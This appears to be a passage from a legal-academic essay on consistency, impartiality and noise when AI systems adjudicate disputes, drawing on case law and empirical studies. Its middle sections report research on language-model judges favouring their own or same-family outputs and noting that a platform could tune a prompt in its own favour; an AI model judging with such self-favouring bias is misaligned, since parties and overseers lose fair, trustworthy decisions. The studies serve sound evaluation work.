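The most recent of these cases, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), involved decisions on a scale familiar to operators of AI systems. In 2021 the Food and Drug Administration rejected over a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes. It had told manufacturers that their marketing plans would be critical, then declined to evaluate the plans of the companies that sued, "for the sake of efficiency". The Supreme Court found the agency's other requirements consistent enough with its earlier guidance. The agency argued that ignoring the plans had made no difference, because it had read indistinguishable plans from other manufacturers and rejected those applications too. The Court sent that question back to the lower court.

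### Claims that need a comparator

The US Constitution guarantees everyone the equal protection of the laws. A person who sues a government body under this guarantee usually needs a *comparator*, someone in a similar position whom the government treated better.

Grace Olech asked the village of Willowbrook, Illinois, to connect her home to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of access across her land, though it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. She attributed the difference to an earlier lawsuit against the village. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one", without belonging to any disadvantaged group. Such a claimant must show that the government intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for doing so.

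Eight years later, the Court refused to extend this to Anup Engquist, who claimed that malice was behind her layoff from Oregon's agriculture department. *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) distinguishes a clear standard, such as the usual 15-foot easement, from decisions that depend on individual judgement. If a police officer on a busy road can stop only some of the speeding drivers, those ticketed cannot complain that others escaped, but they could complain if the officer chose them by race or sex. In the terms used earlier, the Court did not require repeatability where discretion is inherent, but it still required party neutrality.

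Proving a breach of neutrality can be very hard. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), black defendants facing federal charges over crack cocaine said that prosecutors had selected them by race. Their lawyers produced a survey of 24 similar cases their office had closed in a year, and the defendant was black in every one. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough even to obtain the prosecutors' files, because the survey identified nobody of another race whom prosecutors could have charged but didn't. Critics object that the best evidence about such people is in the files the defendants requested. The Court has not decided whether a defendant who proves such a claim would have the charges dismissed.

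### Statistics in an individual case

Warren McCleskey, a black man, killed a white police officer during a robbery in Georgia, and a jury sentenced him to death. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases led by the law professor David Baldus. After allowing for 39 other factors, the researchers found that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white as when the victim was black.

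In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court assumed that the study was valid but still rejected McCleskey's claim by five votes to four. He had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The majority accepted statistics more readily in employment cases, where fewer factors matter and the employer can explain its decisions. Each capital jury is different, weighs countless features of a crime, and cannot be made to explain its verdict. Because discretion is essential to criminal justice, the Court demanded "exceptionally clear proof" that somebody had abused it. The Court also worried that accepting the claim would lead to similar challenges involving other sentences and other groups.

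Justice Brennan, dissenting, called that worry "a fear of too much justice". He pointed out that the death sentence was 2.2 times as common in white-victim cases as in comparable black-victim cases. If p₁ is the rate with white victims and p₀ the rate with black victims, the share of death sentences that would disappear if the victims had been black is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (2.2 − 1) / 2.2 ≈ 55%.

On these figures, a defendant on death row for killing a white person would more likely than not have escaped execution if the victim had been black. The legal scholar Randall Kennedy argued in 1988 that the Court had also overlooked the injury to black communities, whose murdered members were valued less. Justice Powell, who wrote the majority opinion, later told his biographer that he would change his vote.

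The majority was right that an average cannot show in which cases race affected the sentence. But its standard left McCleskey no way to succeed, since he could not rerun his trial with a black victim to see whether the sentence changed.

### China's similar-case search

China has built a consistency rule into court software. In July 2020 its Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases when the law is unclear or conflicting, when a case is going to a judges' meeting or committee, or when a court leader asks for a search. *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), a post on the legal blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, describes the procedure. The judge looks first at *guiding cases*, which the Supreme People's Court selects, then works down through less authoritative decisions and stops at the first level with a match. The judge records the search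 in a file that the parties cannot see. If a party cites a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. The court can answer other citations less formally, for example at a hearing.

Litigants get little from this in practice. Xu (2025) examined more than 10,000 Chinese judgments from 2019 to 2021. In nearly two-thirds of the disputes involving guiding cases, the court did not respond to a party's citation, and Xu found no appeal court that had expressly overturned a decision for failing to follow a guiding case. This evidence suggests that earlier cases bind only weakly, at least when a litigant complains, although *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes China's system as making them binding.

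A judge's superiors have more power to enforce consistency. The Diplomat (2019) reported that some courts were developing software to warn them when a judgment differed significantly from similar ones. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) draws on fieldwork to describe alerts that appear while a judgment is still a draft. Judges must justify the departure to court leaders before proceeding, and internal authorities often define which cases count as similar. According to Ferrari and colleagues, a national AI model called FaXin alerts reviewers whenever a judge departs from its recommendation, and the record is used in the judge's performance review. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) contrasts this central oversight with common-law courts, where the parties test the accuracy of each decision.

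Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, studied Shanghai's "206" system, which finds similar criminal cases and recommends sentences to prosecutors. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its help and 65.6% of those made without it, and the assisted cases took 23% less time. The higher acceptance rate is weak evidence of better sentencing. Ferrari and colleagues note that use of the system has concentrated in simple, high-volume cases, where judges might have accepted more recommendations anyway. Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors struggled to depart from the system's recommended sentence once they had seen it, and that defence lawyers had no access to the system and often didn't know that prosecutors were using it.

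Software can also use a crude measure of similarity between cases. Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), in *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval*, examined benchmarks that score programs on finding relevant criminal judgments. On one benchmark, ranking cases by whether the main charge matched, with keywords to break ties, closed 99.2% of the gap between an ordinary keyword search and the best trained system. The effect varied between benchmarks, and it doesn't prove that the trained systems rely on the charge. But a program could score well on that benchmark without distinguishing a customs officer who steals his neighbour's motorcycle from one who uses his work keys to steal from a customs pound.

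A searchable archive also puts party neutrality at risk. Xu describes Chinese courts checking how many compensation claims a shopper has brought, to decide whether she is a genuine consumer or makes a business of finding defective goods. That may be relevant under Chinese consumer law. In the roof dispute, the same search would bring up the contractor's three earlier defeats, which the adjudicator should usually ignore.

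### Applying the rules to AI adjudicators

The duty to explain departures and the practice of keeping a searchable record both carry over well to AI adjudicators. A language model has no memory of its earlier rulings unless somebody supplies them, so it decides Marszałek's claim without reference to Marsh's. The operator can store every file, decision and set of reasons, and have software retrieve the closest cases before the model decides a new one. Whether a model follows the precedents it receives needs to be tested by experiment. The search should match cases on the listed facts and leave out the parties' names. Both sides should see the results so that they can explain why a poorly matched case differs from theirs. Because one model's errors recur, a long line of its own rulings should carry much less weight than a *jurisprudence constante*.

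The duty has to change when the operator installs a new version of the model. Suppose the old and new versions each decide 90% of yes-or-no claims correctly and make their errors independently. They will disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of claims, so 1,800 in every 10,000 would be decided differently even though accuracy is the same. This may happen even if nobody has announced a new rule or changed the instructions in the prompt. An agency whose human staff changed their decisions in this way would have to acknowledge the change and justify it.

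The operator of an AI adjudicator should have the same duty, since a new model has no access to its predecessor's decisions. Before switching versions, the operator can run both several times on a sample of old files, to separate real changes from noise, and publish the kinds of case in which outcomes shift. If contractors with minor defects used to win and now lose, the operator should give a good reason or correct the new version. As in the Fox dispute, the operator should not penalise people for conduct that the old version allowed. The *Şahin* standard is too lenient here, because an operator can find conflicts between versions before they affect anyone.

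Comparator claims become easier to prove when the adjudicator is an AI system. An investigator with access to the system can create the missing comparator by running a party-swap test on Marszałek's own file, whereas nobody could run such a test on McCleskey's jury. Suppose Marszałek loses 60% of the time under his own name and 20% of the time as Marsh. By Brennan's arithmetic, at least two-thirds of the losses under his own name are due to the name. *Engquist*'s allowance for discretion is also harder to justify for a system that can decide the same file repeatedly on request.

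The US constitutional claims apply to government, so they don't reach most private arbitrators and platforms. A contract or statute would have to give parties an equivalent right, including access to the version of the model that decided their case. Without that access, Marszałek can't get the evidence he needs from the operator, just as the *Armstrong* defendants couldn't get theirs from the government.

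## Legal rules on impartiality

Marszałek can complain of inconsistency only by comparing the decision in his case with another, so he usually has to lose first. The rules on impartiality let him object to the adjudicator at the start. If the person chosen to decide the roof dispute is the customer's business partner, Marszałek can object without waiting for the award or showing that it is wrong.

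### Judges with a stake

Under a long-standing common law rule, no one may judge their own case, and courts apply the rule strictly when a judge has a financial interest in the outcome. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the canal company that had won, even though the judges did not believe the shares had influenced him. A judge in this position should withdraw from the case, a step lawyers call *recusal*.

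A very small financial stake in the verdict can be enough to disqualify a judge. During Prohibition, the mayor of North College Hill, an Ohio village of 1,104 people, tried defendants accused of possessing alcohol. He received $12 for each conviction and nothing for an acquittal, which brought him about $100 a month on top of his salary. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction and a $100 fine. It accepted that some mayors would be too honourable to let $12 sway them, but it asked whether the arrangement offered a "possible temptation to the average man as a judge".

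A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a mayor to try similar cases because he earned the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted and had little control over the city's finances. But a judge can have a stake without profiting personally. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court disqualified a mayor who kept none of the fines he imposed, because they supplied about half of the village's income and he was responsible for its budget.

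The sums were much larger in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). A West Virginia jury had awarded Hugh Caperton and his businesses $50 million against a coal company, Massey. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Brent Benjamin win a seat on the state's highest court. He gave $1,000, the legal maximum, to Benjamin's campaign committee and almost $2.5 million to a political organisation that opposed the sitting judge. He also spent just over $500,000 on advertising and letters. In total, he spent more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won 53.3% of the vote, refused three times to withdraw from the case, and joined a 3–2 majority that overturned the award.

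The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn, without deciding whether he was biased. The majority thought Blankenship had come close to choosing the judge in his own case, and that the size and timing of his spending created too great a risk of bias. Chief Justice Roberts objected in dissent that a "probability of bias" was too vague a standard to apply. When the state court reheard the appeal without Benjamin, Massey won again, so the money may not have changed the result.

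### Actual and apparent bias

A party can also challenge a judge by proving *actual bias*, which means that the judge has prejudged the case or is set against someone in it. Such challenges rarely succeed. According to *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, courts demand strong evidence because they are reluctant to examine a judge's thinking. Even a court willing to do so would learn little, because a prejudiced judge can write respectable reasons for a decision and may sincerely believe them.

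Courts also recognise *apparent bias*, which depends on how the circumstances look to an outsider. The leading English case is *Porter v Magill* (2001). An auditor, John Magill, investigated Westminster council's policy of selling homes in marginal wards to likely Conservative voters. He announced his provisional findings at a televised press conference, then held the council's leader, Shirley Porter, liable for a loss of more than £26 million. The House of Lords asked whether a fair-minded and informed observer would have seen a real possibility of bias. It thought the press conference was an error of judgement, but decided that such an observer would not have seen one.

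For US federal judges, 28 U.S.C. § 455 combines a general standard with fixed rules. Judges must withdraw whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". They must also withdraw in listed situations, such as when they know they have a financial interest in a party, "however small". After full disclosure, the parties may waive an objection based only on appearances, but they cannot waive the listed conflicts.

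The European Court of Human Rights has a similar pair of tests. Stolper (2026), in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Article 6*, explains that under the *subjective* test, the Court looks for evidence of a judge's personal views. Under the *objective* test, it asks whether there are legitimate doubts about a court's impartiality, whatever the judge personally thinks. In *Piersack v. Belgium* (1982), the judge presiding over a murder trial had previously headed the section of the prosecutor's office that dealt with the case. The European Court found a violation without proof that he was prejudiced.

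Appearance is an imperfect substitute for evidence about a judge's mind. A test based on appearance can remove an honest judge who owns ten shares in a party, but not a prejudiced clerk who has no visible connection to anyone. Courts accept these errors because they can verify a shareholding or a former job much more easily than a prejudice.

### Disclosure by arbitrators

The parties can object only to connections they know about. This is a particular problem in arbitration, where the adjudicator is a private professional who may depend on further appointments from the same companies and law firms.

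After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the contractor Halliburton claimed on its insurance with Chubb. The English High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, whom Chubb had proposed, to chair the arbitration. He later accepted appointments in two other arbitrations about the same disaster without telling Halliburton. Chubb had made one of those appointments, so it could have learned how he responded to arguments that Halliburton had never heard.

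In *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that arbitrators have a legal duty to disclose facts that might reasonably give rise to an appearance of bias. The arbitrator, Kenneth Rokison, had breached this duty by not disclosing his appointment in a related case, but the court refused to remove him. It held that a fair-minded observer would not have seen a real possibility of bias, given, among other things, that the law on disclosure had been unclear at the time and the cases were unlikely to overlap much. Failing to disclose a connection can count against an arbitrator without being enough to disqualify him.

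### What a stake would be for an AI system

The mayor in *Ward* had a conflict of interest even though he had no personal share of the fines. A language model's lack of salary, shares or relatives therefore does not rule out a conflict. For an AI adjudicator, it makes more sense to ask who both gains from the outcome and can change the system.

Suppose a platform removes a seller's listing and its AI system decides the seller's appeal. An engineer tests four versions of the system's prompt on 1,000 old appeals. The system upholds 52%, 47%, 45% and 41% of them, and the company chooses the last version because it "reduces excessive payouts". The prompt does not mention the company, and the model would reject appeals from any other platform's sellers just as often. A party-swap test that replaced the company's name with another would therefore find no difference, even though the company has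 biased the system in its own favour.

A vendor can have a stake in a case without being a party to it. If it earned a bonus for every claim its system upheld, it would be in a similar position to the mayor in *Tumey*. A flat fee per case looks more like the salary in *Dugan*, but a large customer may still be able to switch vendors. Suppose a lender brings 9,500 of a vendor's 10,000 cases a year, and the vendor charges the claimant £20 for each. The vendor would lose £190,000 a year if the lender left, which gives the lender influence that a borrower who appears once does not have.

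In 2009, Minnesota's attorney general sued the National Arbitration Forum, whose human arbitrators handled huge numbers of credit card debt claims, for hiding its financial ties to the debt-collection industry. Within days, the Forum agreed to stop taking new consumer cases.

Another kind of conflict involves no money. If Marsh drafts his statement with the language model that decides the dispute, and Marszałek uses a rival company's model, the adjudicator may find Marsh's statement more convincing. The choice of software would then have an irrelevant-party effect. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own output *self-preference*. They have studied it mainly in models that grade other models' answers, and the evidence on legal disputes is still indirect.

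### Evidence of self-preference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than human judges did, and an early Claude model gave its own about 25 points more. They had too little data to say whether this was bias. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models that were better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more.

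The obvious difficulty is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. One solution is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without the writers' names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers calculated

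self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it.

A rank of 1 is best, so a positive number means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. All eight models did so, by an average of 1.22 places. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest effect, at 2.94 places: the other judges gave its answers an average rank of about 4.7, and Sol gave them about 1.7. Claude Opus 5's effect was only 0.97 places, but the other judges already ranked its answers about 2nd on average, so the most it could have been was about 1. In simulated consultations with patients, the average effect was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

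These figures show how a model disagreed with its peers, but the peers could be wrong. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody could yet say whose ranking was better. A model may also apply the same idea of a good medical answer when it writes and when it judges. Legally, such a model is closer to a judge with firm views about how lawyers should write than to one who owns shares in a party.

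The effect extends to other models in the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of openly available models in 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own text, but models favoured answers from their own family by 6.7 percentage points on average. Differences in answer quality can easily distort this measurement. A naive method compares a judge's support for its own family's answers with its support for other families' answers, which may be better or worse. The corrected method avoids this problem by comparing how different judges treat the same family's answers.

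| | Qwen's answers | Yi's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the judge in the same family | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Average support from the other three judges | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Family preference, naive method | +16.0 points | −0.4 points |
| Family preference, corrected method | +7.6 points | +7.6 points |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured answers from their own model families to the same degree. The naive method made Qwen look very biased and Yi look neutral because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

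### Separating bias from quality and uncertainty

Researchers can also compare a model's verdicts with an independent standard. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts independent "gold" judgments of quality from the scores a model gives itself. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. On mathematics problems where one of two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

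That looks like stubborn favouritism, but a model that got a problem wrong may simply be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is merely confused, it should choose that answer just as often. The self-preference that remains is

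P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer).

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods remained after this subtraction. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, it disappeared. GPT-4 chose other models' inferior summaries more often than its own. Some larger models still showed a real effect, especially on factual questions. For example, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's.

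Models can favour their own work even when the marking criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether computer programs would pass particular tests, and ran the tests to check. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass a failing program if it had written the program itself. Such mistakes were rare even for its own programs, and its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100.

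Some careful studies find no self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared models' scores with human scores for the same answers, then subtracted whatever judges from other families had in common. After this adjustment, none of the three model families received significantly higher scores from its own judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the influence of writing style by having ten models choose 20 ready-made story elements from a list of 200. When the models scored these selections without labels, they showed no self-preference after the researchers adjusted for quality and for how strictly each model scored.

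Together, these results suggest that style and familiarity explain the preference better than loyalty does. Awuni and colleagues found that models predicted text from their own family more easily, and controlling for this reduced the family effect by 61%. This is a statistical association, so it doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference.

If style is the main cause of self-preference, removing names from the file will not help much. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges which model had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Other labels can still bias a judge. Chae and colleagues found that models scored the same selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt labeled it "your own selection" instead of another model's. A model's name may not have this effect because the judge may not recognize the name as its own.

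### What developers say

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that the company's interests should get no special weight when Claude informs or advises people. It also tells Claude to evaluate other models, including its successors, without special leniency. OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models must not pursue revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. These commitments are useful, but a model could follow them and still favour text in its own style, as models from both companies did in the tests by Ansari and colleagues.

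When Anthropic released a testing tool called Bloom in 2025, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less self-preference if it reasoned for longer before choosing. This was because the model more often pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, a rudimentary form of recusal, and not because it had become more even-handed between the options.

### Impartiality rules for AI adjudicators

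Disclosure rules are easy to apply to AI adjudicators. Before the adjudicator sees the file, the operator should tell both sides which model will decide the case, who wrote the prompt, who pays the vendor, and how much of the vendor's income comes from each side. The parties should say if they used a language model to draft their statements, so that either can object if it was the adjudicator's own model or a closely related one. These disclosures should go to the parties and not into the prompt, where they might act like the labels in the experiment by Chae and colleagues.

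Structural separation also applies to AI adjudicators, and it matters most when the developer or platform is a party. The company should not choose the model, write the prompt or decide when to replace either. An independent body could make these decisions under a fixed-term contract, with fees that don't depend on who wins. Stolper argues that poor transparency, weak oversight or heavy reliance on AI could raise legitimate doubts about impartiality even when a human judge makes the final decision.

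Recusal is harder to apply to AI adjudicators. A court can replace a judge who owns shares in one of the parties with a judge who doesn't, but another copy of the same model has the same biases, and the results of Awuni and colleagues suggest that a model from the same family may share them. A rival developer's model might favour the other side's text, or have been trained on the first model's output. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of models from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. When every available judge has the same conflict, courts sometimes allow one of them to hear the case out of necessity, as US federal judges did in a 1980 case about their own pay. The operator of an AI adjudicator has less justification for using a conflicted model, since it can usually send the dispute to a human.

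The law relies on appearances largely because it lacks better evidence of bias, so direct testing can partly replace the appearance test. An investigator can have several models rewrite the same statement without changing the facts, then check whether the adjudicator favours the version written by its own model. Such a preference would be evidence of actual bias of a kind that courts can hardly ever obtain about a human judge. Stolper recounts that France has made it a crime to analyse or predict the behaviour of individual judges, but an AI system has no comparable claim to protection.

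A bias test covers only the biases that somebody thought to check, and a clean result would not expose a platform that chose its prompt based on how many appeals the system upheld. A company with a stake in the outcome should therefore have no control over the adjudicator, however well the system performs.

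## Repeating the same case

An erratic arbitrator who upholds 80% of good claims and 20% of bad ones would not break the rules on impartiality. She has no stake in the outcome and no leaning towards either party, but her decisions still depend partly on luck. Detecting this requires giving one file to many adjudicators, or to the same adjudicator many times, and measuring how much the decisions vary. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised this kind of study in their book *Noise* (2021) and called it a *noise audit*.

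### How a noise audit works

The researcher chooses realistic files, removes anything that would identify the original cases, and gives them to people who normally decide such cases. Each person works alone and states their decisions in a form the researcher can compare, such as months in prison or pounds owed. The researcher then calculates the standard deviation of the decisions on each file.

Repeating the same case can reveal inconsistency even if nobody knows the right answer. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an extract from their book, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare adjudicators to teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and a noisy team's shots are scattered. Someone who sees only the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, can still tell which team's shots are scattered, but not which team's are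 off-centre.

When the right answer is known, the two kinds of error combine in a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the decisions. Each decision's error equals the bias plus that decision's deviation from the average decision. Squaring the error gives the squared bias, plus the squared deviation, plus twice the product of the bias and the deviation. The product term averages to zero across decisions because the deviations do.

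Suppose the right sentence is 24 months and three judges give 12, 24 and 36. Their errors of −12, 0 and 12 average zero, so they have no bias, and their mean squared error is (144 + 0 + 144)/3 = 96. A model that always gives 34 months has no noise, but its bias of 10 gives it a mean squared error of 100. By this measure, the model is slightly less accurate than three judges who disagree by up to two years. A model that always gave 33 months would be more accurate than the judges, with a mean squared error of 81.

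The choice of measure also matters, because squaring gives large errors extra weight. Without squaring, the judges are wrong by 8 months on average and the model by 10. Both measures treat a year too many in prison the same as a year too few, though many people would consider the first a worse mistake. The formula also requires a single right answer. In Marmor's robbery case, where any sentence from 8 to 12 years is proportionate, a researcher can measure the noise but has no single correct sentence against which to measure bias.

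Noise has three components. *Level noise* comes from some adjudicators being harsher than others on average. *Pattern noise* comes from their reacting differently to particular cases. *Occasion noise* is variation in one adjudicator's decisions on the same case, like that of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days, an example from strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. Suppose two judges each sentence the same robber and the same fraudster, in months:

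| | Robbery | Fraud | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge B | 22 | 14 | 18 |
| Average | 26 | 12 | 19 |

The judges are each 4 months from the average for the robbery and 2 months for the fraud, so noise² averages (16 + 4)/2 = 10. Judge A is one month harsher than average overall and Judge B one month more lenient, so level noise² is 1. The other 9 arises because A is harsher on the robber and B is harsher on the fraudster. Some of that may be occasion noise, since each judge saw each file only once. To find out how much, the researcher would have to give them the files again after they had forgotten their first answers.

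### Human judges with the same file

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how 50 federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested themselves by reading reports on the same convicted defendants and choosing their sentences. Twenty of the reports came from real cases, with names and other identifying details changed. In 16 of those cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. In one case, from a category covering extortion and racketeering, the sentences ranged from 3 years to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine.

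A few eccentric judges do not explain the disagreement. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, the judges disagreed about whether to impose prison in 12 of the 20 cases. Judges with more than five years' experience disagreed about as much as the rest. Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges by severity in 13 cases and found only two who were consistently harsh and one who was consistently lenient. One judge with a middling average rank gave the most lenient sentence in one case and the second harshest in another. In later terminology, most of the disagreement was pattern noise rather than level noise. Some of it may have been occasion noise, which the study could not separate out because no judge saw the same file twice.

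The study's main weakness is that no real defendant would serve these sentences. Partridge and Eldridge conceded that the judges must have thought less carefully than they would in court. They found a similar spread among experienced judges sentencing familiar crimes, which is reassuring but indirect evidence.

In *Noise in judicial decision-making*, Uhl and Pickett (2025) studied 232 candidates who sentenced the same offender in an examination for early-career judges in Poland. The candidates had 390 minutes to read a court file of more than 100 pages, choose a sentence and justify it in writing. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would therefore have chosen the same type of sentence only about 39% of the time. Even candidates who chose the same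 type differed on the amount, with prison terms ranging from a few months to several years.

The Polish exam is stronger evidence than the 1974 study because the candidates' careers depended on their answers, which gave them good reason to read the file closely. Judges who answer a hypothetical question carelessly can produce a spread that would not occur in court, and the researcher cannot separate it from real disagreement. Uhl calls such answers "cheap talk". The candidates were also at a similar stage of their careers, so differences in experience are a less likely explanation for their disagreement. But candidates may write for their examiners, and each decided only one case, once, so the noise cannot be divided into level, pattern and occasion noise.

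### Models compared with retired judges

Language models usually do well on the same kind of test. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), from the University of Haifa, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers prompted the models with a bare instruction, an instruction with examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. Katz and Zamir also found little noise when they tested AI judges.

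The Haifa study goes further and suggests that models can be *more accurate* than judges. It accepts that nobody knows the correct sentence and uses the judges' average as a stand-in. Every model was closer to that average than the judges typically were, and the study argues that a model which passes this test is "closer to any plausible ground truth".

That does not follow. The table compares the three judges who gave 12, 24 and 36 months with a model that always gives 16 and another that always gives 34. It shows their mean squared errors if the right sentence is 24 months, and if it is 30.

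| Right sentence | Three judges | Model that always gives 16 | Model that always gives 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 96 | 64 | 100 |
| 30 months | 132 | 196 | 16 |

The judges' average is 24 months, so the Haifa test is equivalent to the first row. The model that gives 16 months passes, and the model that gives 34 narrowly fails. But if all robbers of this kind deserve 30 months, then the judges are too lenient on average, the model that passed is less accurate than they are, and the model that failed is far more accurate. The test establishes accuracy only if the judges' average is close to correct, and the judges' decisions cannot show whether it is.

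Two cases also provide little evidence of whether the models respond to the merits. A Haifa pilot study, *Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), provides more because it used real cases. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' sentences and were consistent across repeated runs and between models. But a model that imitates courts also reproduces their mistakes. One that perfectly predicted the Georgia death sentences in the Baldus study would also have reproduced the effect of the victim's race.

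### The order of the evidence

A model can give a stable answer that depends on something irrelevant, such as which side's evidence comes last. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. Each model rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10 in 720 trials. The researchers varied the order of the passages and sometimes asked for an interim rating after the first. They compared the results with those of an earlier experiment on Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

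| | Rating with innocence evidence last | Rating with guilt evidence last | Difference | Difference with an interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 | 1.77 |

Both models and the human participants gave more weight to whatever came last. This order effect was much smaller in the newer model, and giving an interim rating increased it for both models and the humans. Telling GPT-4o to work carefully and thoroughly reduced its order effect by about 0.3 points. Telling it to act as a legal expert or to be ready to justify its rating made no reliable difference, and no instruction removed the effect.

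Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 left the pattern almost unchanged, so random word choice was not the cause. An operator who always put the contractor's statement first and the customer's second could therefore run the file a thousand times and get consistent awards, all biased towards the customer. The audit has to include files in both orders. It should also use the same stages as the live system, because asking for a preliminary view can change the final one.

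### Runs, wording and versions

A model may pick different winners when given identical text more than once. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) summarised 500 US appeals in which one of three judges had dissented, and gave each summary to three models 20 times at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer changed at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o's in 43% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's in 50.4%. These models are now old, and the researchers chose hard cases. A legal expert compared pairs of answers that reached opposite results and found the analysis sound in every one. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments, so a party who read one answer could not have told that another run might favour the other side.

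Noise is often concentrated in a few cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict, though for half the questions the figure was about 5% or less. Some of these differences came from swapping the order of the answers. A majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

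Rewording the instructions usually has a larger effect than running them again. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), five models graded text under five versions of the same instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.89 when the instructions were identical. When the wording changed, it averaged 0.40 across the main tasks, and the paper's text puts it as low as 0.24. Agreement was 0.80 for people who graded with the same reworded instructions.

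In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 models judge each item twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one, to separate the effect of rewording from the variation between identical runs. Rewording reduced agreement by 3 to 6 percentage points when the models chose between two options, but by 18 points when they rated a summary from 1 to 5. On those ratings, Claude Haiku gave the same answer 99.8% of the time when the instruction was identical and 79.2% when it was reworded. An audit that only repeated the prompt would have given it an almost perfect score. If the same holds for disputes, a model's decision on who wins may be more stable than its decision on how much to award.

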